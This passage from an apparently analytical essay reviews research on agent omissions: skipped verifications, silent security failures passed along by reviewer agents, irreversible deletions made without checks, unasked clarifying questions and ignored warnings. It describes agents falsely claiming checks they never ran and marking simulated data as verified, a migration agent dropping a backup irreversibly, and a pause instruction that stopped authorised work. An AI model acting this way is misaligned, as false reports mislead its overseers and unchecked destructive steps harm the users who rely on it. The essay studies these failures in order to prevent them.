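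| | Comparison always works | Comparison never works |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lose records | 8 | 10 |
| Of these, comparison skipped | 8 (100%) | 8 (80%) |
| Runs that succeed | 92 | 90 |
| Of these, comparison skipped | 72 (78%) | 72 (80%) |

In the first column, a comparison would have prevented all eight losses, although the agent also skipped it in 78% of the successful runs. A high skip rate in successful runs therefore does not rule out the omission as a cause. The useful evidence is the difference in skip rates between runs with losses and successful runs, which is 22 points when the comparison works and zero when it does not.

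*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, found MAST's "incorrect verification" more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The label applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. No other failure in the study separated the two groups as well. If half of an agent's runs fail, a run with this label has about an 83% chance of having failed for Gemini-3-Flash, but only about 65% for GPT-OSS-120B.

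Part of the gap may come from how the label is defined. An agent that checks a wrong final answer and accepts it counts as having verified incorrectly, while an agent with a right answer has fewer chances to make that error. Hard tasks could also cause both bad answers and bad checks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that only a re-run with the check changed can separate these possibilities from a causal effect.

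### How a missing safeguard passes from one agent to the next

Sometimes a check passes even though it could never have found the fault. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that write or repair security-sensitive code. It defines a silent failure as code that runs and passes the available tests but still has a security weakness.

The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and got 1,030 usable runs. A security scanner and a scoring formula flagged 252 of these runs as suspicious, and the researchers read them by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures. Two researchers independently reviewed a sample of 35 cases and reached substantial but imperfect agreement.

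| Type of silent failure | Cases | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Omission (the agent left out a protection the task called for) | 82 (48%) | 48 |
| Inadequacy (the agent added a protection that attackers can get round) | 36 (21%) | 22 |
| Introduction (the agent added a new weakness) | 52 (31%) | 5 |

In one case, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text, so r was zero for this fault however often the agent ran them.

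Four of the seven systems divide the work among agents with different roles. One task required code that reads a file named by the user, which is unsafe unless the code restricts the user to a particular folder. The planning agent listed the steps of reading the file and formatting the response but omitted this restriction. The engineering agent implemented the plan as written. The reviewing agent checked the code against the plan and approved it.

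The planner, the engineer and the reviewer could each have prevented the weakness, so all three omissions pass the but-for test. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the planner because the gap first became visible in its output. This resembles the earliest-correction rule for locating a decisive step. But the reviewer's job is to catch what the planner and the engineer miss, and by that norm there is at least as much reason to attribute the failure to the reviewer's omission.

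Of the 115 silent failures in these four systems, 87 followed one of three patterns in which a reviewer let the fault through. In 60 of the 87, an agent that planned or designed the work had left out a protection or specified a weak one, except in one case where it added a weakness. In the other 27, the design introduced a new weakness. These numbers do not measure how good the reviewers were, because the researchers collected only faults that survived to the end. Even a reviewer that caught nine in ten faults would appear in this data only through the ones it missed.

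A rough comparison of whole systems avoids some of this problem. The four multi-agent systems had 115 silent failures in about 600 runs (19%), and the three single-agent systems had 55 in about 450 (12%). Dividing the work did not visibly reduce silent failures, but the comparison is unfair because the larger teams wrote more files in which a weakness could appear, and because a system whose code often fails the ordinary tests has fewer chances to fail silently.

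Reviewers may miss these faults because all seven systems used the same model, so a reviewer would plausibly overlook what the engineer overlooked. On 26 of the tasks, at least three systems produced the same weakness, and these account for 107 of the 170 cases. But the tasks and prompts were also much the same, and it is unclear from the study which of these explains the overlap. The study also does not show that larger models have the problem to the same extent, though Feng and colleagues found high shares of unfulfilled obligations in newer models, which suggests that it persists.

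The pattern also occurs outside code. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, and the team still gave a confident answer. The paper classifies this as inadequate output checking, although an agent that receives a summary from another agent may not have the material it needs to check that summary.

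### Irreversible actions without a check

A weakness in a program can stay harmless until somebody attacks it, which leaves time for a later check. There is often less time when an agent changes files and databases directly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models, including a case similar to the migration. An agent moving a database dropped the backup before it had finished transferring the data, which left no way to recover when the migration ran into problems.

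In another example, an agent had to change the permissions on a set of files but leave certain files alone. It assumed it knew who owned them and never checked. In a related case, an agent applied the change to everything without first working out which files qualified. A third agent kept using an old description of a database after somebody renamed its columns, so its queries either failed or returned wrong results without an error.

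The three examples differ mainly in t. The agent with the outdated description can look again and repeat its queries, provided nobody has relied on the wrong results. Changing file permissions overwrites the old ones, so a mistake can be repaired only if someone has a record of them. Checking whether the transfer is complete would have been enough a minute earlier, but once the backup is gone, the check can reveal missing data but cannot restore it.

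An agent therefore needs to check before an irreversible step, and the check is easiest to enforce there because there are usually few such steps. The examples do not show how often agents skip it, since the researchers chose them to illustrate categories of failure. None of these categories is specific to skipped checks. Dropping the backup counts as a planning error, the unverified file owners as a false assumption, and the outdated description as a failure to notice a change in the environment. Anyone counting omissions would therefore have to go back to the runs.

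### Experiments that add a check

Adding a check and measuring the change in success tests all three conditions at once. If success rises from s₀ to s₁, the share of failures removed is

(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

which estimates P, minus any good results that the check spoiled.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues tried this on two systems. ChatDev writes software using agents that play roles in a company. In one redesign, the agents repeated their work until the one playing chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review. The other system solved mathematics problems. The researchers first added a verification section to its prompt, then tried a new team with a separate verifying agent.

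| Change | Success before | Success after | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, repeated review until confirmed | 25.0% | 40.6% | 21% |
| Mathematics with GPT-4, verification in the prompt | 84.8% | 89.8% | 33% |
| Mathematics with GPT-4, separate verifier | 84.8% | 85.5% | 5% |

The gain from the separate verifier was not statistically significant, although the same team gained more than four points with GPT-4o. Even the best change left two-thirds of the failures. It is unclear how much of the gain came from checking, because a repeated review gives the team more attempts at the task. Rewriting ChatDev's role instructions, without the repeated review, raised its success by 9.4 points.

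Another experiment shows what a perfect check might achieve. ChainSWE, a benchmark by Qirui Jin and colleagues (2026), has coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. In one condition, each agent inherits the code as its earlier repairs left it. In the other, the experimenters reset the code to a correct state before each new bug. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs with the reset and 36.5% without it, and that the inherited code accounts for 48% of the failures on later bugs. The reset acts like a check between bugs that always finds the fault and gets it repaired in time. By the formula above, it removes 35% of failures, and a real check at the same points would probably remove fewer.

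An agent may be more likely to find a mistake when it appears to come from another source. In an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe, the researchers moved wrong claims about mathematics and logic problems, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. This suggests that asking the migration agent "are you sure the counts are right?" is a weak check, and that presenting the same counts as tool output would work better. The experiment tested single claims, so it is unclear whether the advantage holds across a long run.

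A check can also apply to an agent's standing instructions instead of its results. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) describes a telephone-support agent whose instructions a program updated ten times from experience. The paper's method tests each edit for contradictions and repetition against the related instructions. The final agent scored 0.661 on a measure that requires it to succeed at a task three times out of three, compared with 0.191 for a method that kept the instructions as plain text. The plain-text method also guarded against conflicts, so the experiment compares two kinds of checking and provides little evidence about the effect of having no check. It also used one model in one domain, and the two methods had different computing budgets.

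### Claiming a check that never happened

Suppose the migration agent writes "row counts compared, all correct" at step 37 without comparing anything. It has done two things wrong. Skipping the comparison is an omission, and falsely reporting that it was done is a commission.

The false claim can do harm that the omission alone would not. Let V be 1 if the agent compares the row counts, K be 1 if it says that it has, and U be 1 if the database administrator compares them herself. She does so only when the agent has not reported a comparison:

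U = 1 − K

L = D × E × (1 − V)(1 − U)

The agent skips the comparison (V = 0) but claims to have done it (K = 1), so the administrator doesn't compare the counts (U = 0) and the company loses its records. If the agent had skipped the comparison without claiming to have done it, the administrator would have compared the counts and saved the records. The omission and the false claim are both but-for causes of the loss, but the omission is one only because the claim kept the administrator from checking.

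The skipped comparison and the false claim also differ under the defaults discussed earlier. If no rule requires the comparison, skipping it may not violate any norm, but the false claim violates one that nearly every company has, written or not. A default of doing nothing also excuses the omission but not the claim.

A false claim is also easier to find, because it appears in the log. If an agent writes "row counts compared", a program can search the earlier steps for a query that counts rows. This works whenever the check should have left its own log entry, but a reviewing agent leaves none when it reads code already in front of it. Bai and colleagues' reviewer approved the unsafe file-reading code after checking whether it was complete. It did not claim to have checked security, but a manager who saw the approval could easily have assumed it had.

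The false claims of completion in BABA-Bench suggest that false reports of checks matter in practice. Those claims are about the work itself, though, and agents may falsely report checks more or less often.

Punishing only the false claim would be a mistake, because an agent that learned only to stop making it would still skip the comparison. The company can prevent both by having the tool that erases databases count the rows itself, print both totals and stop until someone approves them. For a reviewing agent, the nearest equivalent is to require it to name each thing it checked and the line of code it relied on. If an approval has no entry for security, the administrator can then see that she still has to check it.

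## What harm follows when an agent does not ask a question?

A question needs somebody else to answer it, unlike a task such as counting rows, which an agent can do alone. An agent that does not ask has to supply the answer itself, and later steps of the run depend on what it chose.

In the migration, the agent decides at step 3 that an account is inactive if nobody has logged into it for a year. Suppose it saves a list of these accounts at step 8 and deletes everything on the list at step 20. A check that it deleted exactly the accounts on the list would pass, because the list was built using the same mistaken definition. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make the general point that later steps build on an early unverified assumption, until the agent may be relying on inferences it never compared with the facts.

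Correction also gets harder as the run goes on. At step 8 the agent would only have to write a new list. At step 21 it would have to copy accounts back from the old database, and after step 38 it can't correct anything.

Undefined words cause the same trouble outside invented cases. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by Wang and colleagues gives an example in which someone asks an agent to show "churned" users. The agent counts everyone who has not logged in for 30 days, although the organisation has its own definition of churn.

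### What a question is worth

Asking has costs. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three: a question interrupts a person, the work waits for the reply, and too many questions wear down the user's trust. Their rule is that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds these costs. They leave the full calculation to future work, but a simple version is

value of asking = w × g × H − c

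Here w is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, and g is the chance that asking would correct it, which requires the agent to get an answer in time and use it. H is the loss that the correction would avoid, and c is the loss from asking.

Suppose losing the records would cost the company $50,000, the agent's reading has a 20% chance of being wrong, and asking a question works 80% of the time. Asking costs $30 in delay and the administrator's time. If the agent wrongly deletes the records, repair costs another $500.

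| When the agent asks | Loss avoided (H) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | $50,000 | $7,970 |
| Step 30 | $49,500 | $7,890 |
| After step 38 | $0 | −$30 |

With these figures, asking at step 4 is worthwhile unless the agent is more than about 99.9% sure of its reading. But if the agent is unsure about something trivial, such as what to call a log file, and a bad name costs $20 to fix, asking is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $20 − $30, or about −$27, so it should pick a name without asking.

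The agent's decision has to be judged by what it could have known at the time. An investigator who reads the log afterwards knows that the reading was wrong, so to them w looks like 1. If only one writer in 10,000 would have meant closed accounts, the question at step 4 would have been worth $4 − $30 = −$26. Not asking would then have been the right decision, even in the rare run where it was a but-for cause of the loss.

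The formula also can't help an agent that never noticed a second meaning, because the agent treats w as zero and no question seems worth asking. The first thing to test is therefore whether agents notice that something is missing.

### Complete, vague and interactive tasks

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 500 real bug reports for open-source Python projects as summaries too vague to work from. Agents then tried to fix the bugs in three settings: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report. In the third setting, the instructions required the agents to ask the user questions.

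All six models fixed more bugs with the answers than without them, but none fixed as many as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. In absolute terms, Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6% of the bugs when it could ask and Haiku 26.8%.

In a second experiment, agents could choose whether to ask questions, and each agent received either the full report or the summary. The table shows how often the agents made each kind of mistake when the instructions were neutral about asking and when the instructions strongly encouraged it.

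| Model | Vague report, no question (neutral → strong) | Full report, needless question (neutral → strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Sonnet 3.5 and Llama asked more about all reports, including those that lacked nothing. Only Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds, asking needlessly and failing to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked only at the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would count as having missed the problem.

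These are older models, but the pattern continues in newer ones. Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from each of a set of existing benchmark tasks, producing 285 variants. The next table covers 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, where agents use software tools, and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair code. A success means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete, may ask | Attempts with a question |
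|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Atlas* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro* | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The first column overstates the agents' performance because the researchers kept only tasks that certain reference models had already solved. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score 100% on MCP-Atlas because of that selection, and some of their drop might have appeared if they had simply tried the tasks again with complete instructions. The gain from asking avoids this problem because it is measured on the same incomplete tasks, with and without the chance to ask.

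Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause agents more trouble than deleting it. Agents confidently made wrong assumptions about what the phrase meant, but they could sometimes notice that a detail was missing. "Inactive accounts" is a similarly vague phrase.

### Several missing answers at once

The migration needs only one answer, but each of the 300 tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has three to five gaps. The benchmark includes only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking. The results below are for the half of the tasks that involve writing database queries.

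| Model | Success, complete | Success, gaps and may ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the software tasks, success fell from between 67% and 85% to between 1% and 9%.

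Some of this collapse is arithmetic. The tasks have 3.8 gaps on average, so an agent that independently finds each gap with a probability of 61% finds all of them in about 15% of attempts. It finds them all at least once in three attempts about 40% of the time, close to Opus 4.6's result. The same calculation gives 36% for Gemini but only 1% for GPT-5.4, so it is a rough explanation at best. But it suggests that an agent can ask most of the right questions and still usually fail.

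If a task needs four answers and the agent asks for none of them, asking only one question would still have left it three answers short, and it would have failed. None of the four omissions is therefore a but-for cause, although together they caused the failure. The case has the same structure as Sartorio's chemical plant example, but with four buttons instead of two. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each omission a degree of responsibility of 1/4.

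An experimenter who ran an insertion test by supplying one answer at a time would see no effect from any of them, and would instead have to supply all four and then remove them one by one.

### When is an answer still useful?

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing directly. They switched off the agents' ability to ask and inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same agent needed with complete instructions. In the figures below, success again means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

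| Missing information | Complete | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce (MCP-Atlas) | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Which data to use (MCP-Atlas) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| What to produce (SWE-Bench Pro) | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Which rules apply (SWE-Bench Pro) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that doesn't know what it should produce has to find out almost immediately. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through raised the success rate by at least 12 points over no answer, for every kind of missing information. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion in their summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row of results rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

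They explain the decline with a quantity called commitment, C(t), the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. The value of an answer then has an upper limit:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The reason given is that an agent can't undo the actions it has already taken. But an agent can often rewrite code, which may be why late answers helped more on SWE-Bench Pro.

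The limit can also be far too high. In the migration, only the saved list and the deletion depend on what "inactive" means, so C is 2/38 at the end, and the formula allows an answer to keep up to 95% of its value. The answer is actually worth nothing by then, because the agent has erased the old database, a step that doesn't depend on the meaning of "inactive". Counting actions misses this because one irreversible step can matter more than all the others.

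Delay in getting an answer wastes work even when it does not cause failure. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated company, Gulati and colleagues measured what share of the actions agents took before receiving an answer were ones that agents with complete instructions did not take. The share rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through a run to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. These figures are upper limits on waste, because some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

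In 300 further sessions in the same simulated company, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task had something missing. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude (3% against 11%), so the number of questions does not explain success here.

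The simulated user also always replies, which is a generous assumption. These sessions don't show how often agents stop to ask in real workplaces, where a question may go unread for hours.

### Asking once and not again

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave agents eight simulated lives to manage for 60 days each. In each life, the agent had to discover 24 matters on its own, such as an unpaid premium, and deal with each before a deadline. Success rates ranged from 23.6% for Grok 4.6 to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

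In one run, an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped. It tried to ask for clarification on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the people it needed were available again, and its input still contained both times and the user's wish to keep both options. It did not go back to the question before the deadline on day 22.

Zhang and colleagues use this run to illustrate failures to take or adjust an available action, which made up 21.3% of the 1,936 failures they classified. The category also includes ineffective actions, so this figure is not the share of failures caused by inaction. In another 21.3% of cases, the record did not show what had gone wrong.

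Never asking and not asking again are different omissions, though MAST's category for failing to ask could cover both. Suppose the migration agent asks the administrator a question at step 4, gets an automatic reply that she is away until step 15, and carries on. The agent's omission is that it doesn't message her again between steps 15 and 37. A program that searches the log for a question would miss this, because the log contains one. The agent would also satisfy a rule that it must ask before acting on an unclear instruction, unless the rule requires an answer.

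The two omissions also need different remedies. An agent that never asked may not have noticed the ambiguity, whereas the Gemini agent had noticed it and needed a way to keep the question open. Zhang and colleagues restarted its run from a saved state three times with each of two reminders. A general reminder to review unfinished work did not help. With a reminder that specifically mentioned following up and retrying, the agent sent the question in one of the three runs, but only on day 22, and it carried out the agreed solution on day 27. If five days is typical, asking would have been useful only until about day 17, well before the deadline.

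Agents reliably followed up when an office told them how. In 99 cases the office returned a request and named the field to correct, and in another 126 it resolved only part of the matter and specified a follow-up. In all 225 cases, the agents sent an accepted follow-up in time.

An agent sometimes fails to ask again because of a note it wrote itself. An agent using the Qwen model had a request rejected on day 19, guessed that another record was missing, and saved a note to retry when that record arrived. On day 24 it reported that it was still waiting, although nothing in the rejection referred to such a record. An investigator should look for the note as well as the missing retry, because writing the note was an action that led to the omission.

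Zhang and colleagues tested how strongly such notes affect behaviour by giving a Qwen model a false note forbidding contact. The model sent a permitted question in 5 of 60 trials with the false note and in all 60 with a corrected one. They wrote the notes themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often agents invent such rules.

### The case for working it out alone

There is a serious argument that a good agent infers what it can and proceeds without asking. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, agents reliably solved 35 of the 100 incomplete SWE-Bench Pro tasks anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the incomplete tasks without asking, at 79%, and did no better when it could ask.

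Extra questions also help less and less. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user and counted its questions over 300 attempts. When the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points of partial credit. With no description of the user, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points. With a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points, which is 2.3 more points for 80 more questions.

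Agents that explore first also ask better questions. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* explored the code and then asked about four questions per bug, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six at once, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Trinh and colleagues found a stronger effect. When they gave Opus 4.6 only the instructions and no access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. In the migration, the agent might not see that "inactive" is ambiguous until it lists the tables and finds one column for closing dates and another for last logins.

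This supports delaying a question until the agent has done some reading, which takes little effort and is reversible, but not deleting accounts on a guess. The success rates also make guessing look better than it is. An agent that picks between two meanings at random gets at least one of three attempts right 87.5% of the time, but a company runs its migration only once, and a single guess is right half the time.

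Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that most benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as a verified answer, while asking a question uses up turns and may cause the agent to fail the task. An agent trained on such scores has little reason to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead measures which kinds of information help most with software tasks and uses the results to design training objectives.

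Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that did not, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database queries also helped on software tasks. Without the final reward, a question earns a positive reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. That threshold is the same whatever the stakes, which is reasonable in a benchmark where every gap blocks the task. A company training an agent on its own work could scale the reward by the loss that each answer would prevent, so that the agent learns to ask about deletions but choose file names itself.

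## How often do agents see a warning sign and carry on?

A warning sign is evidence against something the agent believes or is about to do. The migration agent needed someone to tell it what "inactive" meant, but it could see from the tool's output at step 12 that the backup was empty, because the file size was zero. It had 25 more steps in which to report this.

### Where a warning can stop

A warning sign prevents harm only if it reaches an agent or a person who then acts on it. This can fail to happen in four ways, and each leads to a version of the migration in which the company loses its records.

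| Case | In the migration | What is missing | Whose omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | The tool prints "success" and leaves out the file size | A look at the file itself | The agent's if it was supposed to look, otherwise the tool designers' |
| Unmentioned | The output shows zero bytes, and the agent goes on to the next table | A report and a new backup | The agent's |
| Overridden | The agent writes "0 bytes, probably a display error" and goes on | A pause or a new backup | The agent's |
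| Unanswered | The agent tells the administrator, hears nothing and erases the database | A reply | The administrator's, and the agent's if it should have waited |

An agent can't report a file size it never saw, so missing that warning isn't a failure to report. The agent may still have failed to look at the file, but that counts against it only if a rule or ordinary practice required it to look.

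Ignoring a warning without mentioning it and explaining it away lead to the same loss but need different remedies. An agent that never mentions the zero may not have noticed it, and a tool that printed "backup is empty" might be enough to fix that. If the agent explains the zero away, it has noticed it, so a clearer message would probably change little. The tool calls may be identical in both cases, so an investigator can tell them apart only if the system keeps the agent's reasoning text. A remark in that text doesn't count as a report, since nobody at the company may read it before step 38.

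The agent follows the company's reporting rule but erases the old database even though the administrator has not answered. A rule about reporting failed backups therefore has to state what the agent must not do while it waits.

### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues also checked the 95 failed runs behind the earlier figures on delay for evidence that contradicted the agent's mistake and appeared before the failure became visible. They found such evidence in 68 runs (72%), and in 32 of those it was already there when the agent made the mistake.

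| What the agents did with the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on it | 7 |
| Had it in their input and never mentioned it | 41 |
| Acknowledged it and continued | 19 |
| Other (presumably no agent saw it) | 1 |

In one of the 19 runs, an agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The 27 runs without contrary evidence are closer to cases where the agent doesn't see a warning sign, because it would have had to look for one.

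Agents also left warnings unanswered, but only warnings from other agents. In 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and no other agent followed up. Wang and colleagues counted these runs separately, so some may also be among the 68. A request that names nobody raises the problem of the flowers again, because any of the other agents could have checked and none had promised to.

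In 34 runs the agent responded to the trouble, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same trouble came back in another form. The migration agent would do this if it saw the zero, ran the same broken backup command again, and accepted the second "success".

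The finding that no response worked follows from how the study chose its errors. For each run, it counted only the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any fault the agents had fully repaired. Agents did repair errors in some of these runs. In 11 of them, Wang and colleagues placed the start of the failure later than Who&When's human experts had, mostly because the agents had repaired the error the experts marked and then failed through a different one.

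Selection also affects the figure of 7 in 68. Every run in the sample failed, so the sample leaves out any run in which an agent acted on a warning and succeeded. Suppose that ignoring a warning always leads to failure, while acting on it rescues 80% of runs. If agents acted on 36% of warnings, only about 10% of the failed runs would show an agent acting, which is roughly 7 in 68. If acting rescued 95% of runs, the same 10% would mean that agents acted on about 70% of warnings. The study is good evidence that ignored warnings are common among failed runs, but it can't show how often agents ignore warnings across all runs.

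Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how closely human annotators would agree with it. Claude read each complete run knowing that the run had failed, which made contrary evidence easier to spot than it was for an agent halfway through the task. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the systems are older than today's agents.

Some agents may also have lost the chance to respond. Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and writes code, produced 29 of the runs. In 55% of these, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

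Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they did not re-run any with a reviewer added. A reviewer might have behaved like the agent that verified the gyms.

Agents also miss warning signs that a reader would have to infer from the log. In Rahman and colleagues' collection, 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake were ones where the agent never noticed its first mistake.

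### Warnings about a faulty tool

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by planting a fault, issuing a warning, and counting every run whether or not it fails. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) does this with services that give wrong answers without an error message.

The agents had to find out how many of the 400 records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the service didn't do what the agent asked, for example by ignoring one of the conditions, and returned a plausible but wrong number. It returned the same number when the agent asked again, and it never showed the records themselves, so the agent could not count them.

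The warning came from a check that uses only arithmetic. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 human samples, of which 30 are from the liver. A service that ignores the organ in a query returns 100 for human liver samples and 100 for human samples not from the liver. These counts should add up to 100 but add up to 200, so at least one is wrong. A program sent the extra queries and warned the agent when the totals didn't match.

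The table shows averages for seven openly available models. "Permission" means a short addition to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined".

| Condition | Wrong answers when the service was faulty | Correct answers when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, no permission | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Permission only | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning only | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 83.5% |
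| The program withholds counts that fail the check | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone made almost no difference, although the agents took some notice of it. Their average reported confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning. In 40% of the wrong answers, the agent mentioned the warning, so in at least those cases it noticed the warning and carried on.

An answer that mentions the warning is better than one that doesn't. An agent that writes "the count is 100, but a consistency check failed" has reported the problem, and what happens next depends on the user. Dip and colleagues score both kinds of answer as wrong, which is right for measuring accuracy but doesn't show whether the agent told the user about the warning.

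Carrying on after a warning is sometimes right, because some warnings are false. Dip and colleagues also had another language model judge each run from the results of the check, and it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. If a quarter of a company's tool calls are faulty, about 66% of such flags are correct. If one call in a hundred is faulty, only about 6% are, so an agent that stopped at every flag would nearly always stop needlessly, whereas adding a sentence about the flag to its answer would take little effort. The agents in the experiment had less justification for carrying on, because the counting check comes close to proving a fault. It assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not, and that the catalogue does not change between queries.

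### What the permission changed

The permission contained no information about the service. It only added an acceptable way to end the task, and it had no effect when there was no warning. The agents therefore seem to have had enough evidence to doubt the number after a warning, but they treated giving one as a requirement of the task. Dip and colleagues call this a default of giving a number.

Using that default to judge omissions has the same weakness as using any other standard based on an agent's usual behaviour, and here one short addition to the prompt is enough to change that behaviour.

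The result also limits what restarting an agent a hundred times can show about whether it could have acted otherwise. An agent that reports every suspect number under one prompt may withhold such numbers in most runs once the prompt permits that, so its consistent reporting is better evidence about the prompt than about what the model can do.

The prompt writer's omission can also be a cause. Adding permission to say there was no number cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. If the permission never turns a good answer into a wrong one, it would have prevented about 74% of the wrong answers in the warned runs without it. Leaving it out was a but-for cause of those answers, alongside the agent's failure to act on the warning. It is less clear whether the writer is to blame, since few people would have known beforehand that a prompt asking for a number needs to allow for not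 having one.

The improvement varied by model. With both the warning and the permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across the seven models. Three newer OpenAI models also differed.

| Model | No warning | Warning | Warning and permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

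The warning alone was enough for Sol, while Luna was wrong nearly half the time even with permission. On tasks with no fault, the models' correct answers fell from 92.1% to 71.8% when the program issued warnings and recovered only to 78.7% with the permission added. When the prompt told them to run the check themselves, they gave wrong answers in 4.5% of faulty runs but got only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks right. Similarly, an instruction to pause stopped GPT-4o from finishing authorised work.

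These results are limited because the three newer models come from one company, and the researchers ran them on an internal platform whose logs they cannot release. They also planted the faults in services they had built. But the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Of the 15 public research services they probed, 11 answered at least one plausible mistake with a normal-looking result, and one count was 691 times too large.

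With both the warning and the permission, the agents gave fewer wrong answers, but they also gave the correct count less often, in 5.0% of faulty runs compared with 16.4% with neither. In most of the rest, they said they could not determine the count, which is useful if somebody can then find it another way.

The migration has the same structure if the company's prompt says only "move the records and report when the migration is complete", because completion is then the only ending the prompt mentions. Adding "if you cannot confirm the backup, stop and say so" gives the agent a second acceptable ending. These results suggest it could help an agent that has noticed the zero, but it would not help one that hasn't.

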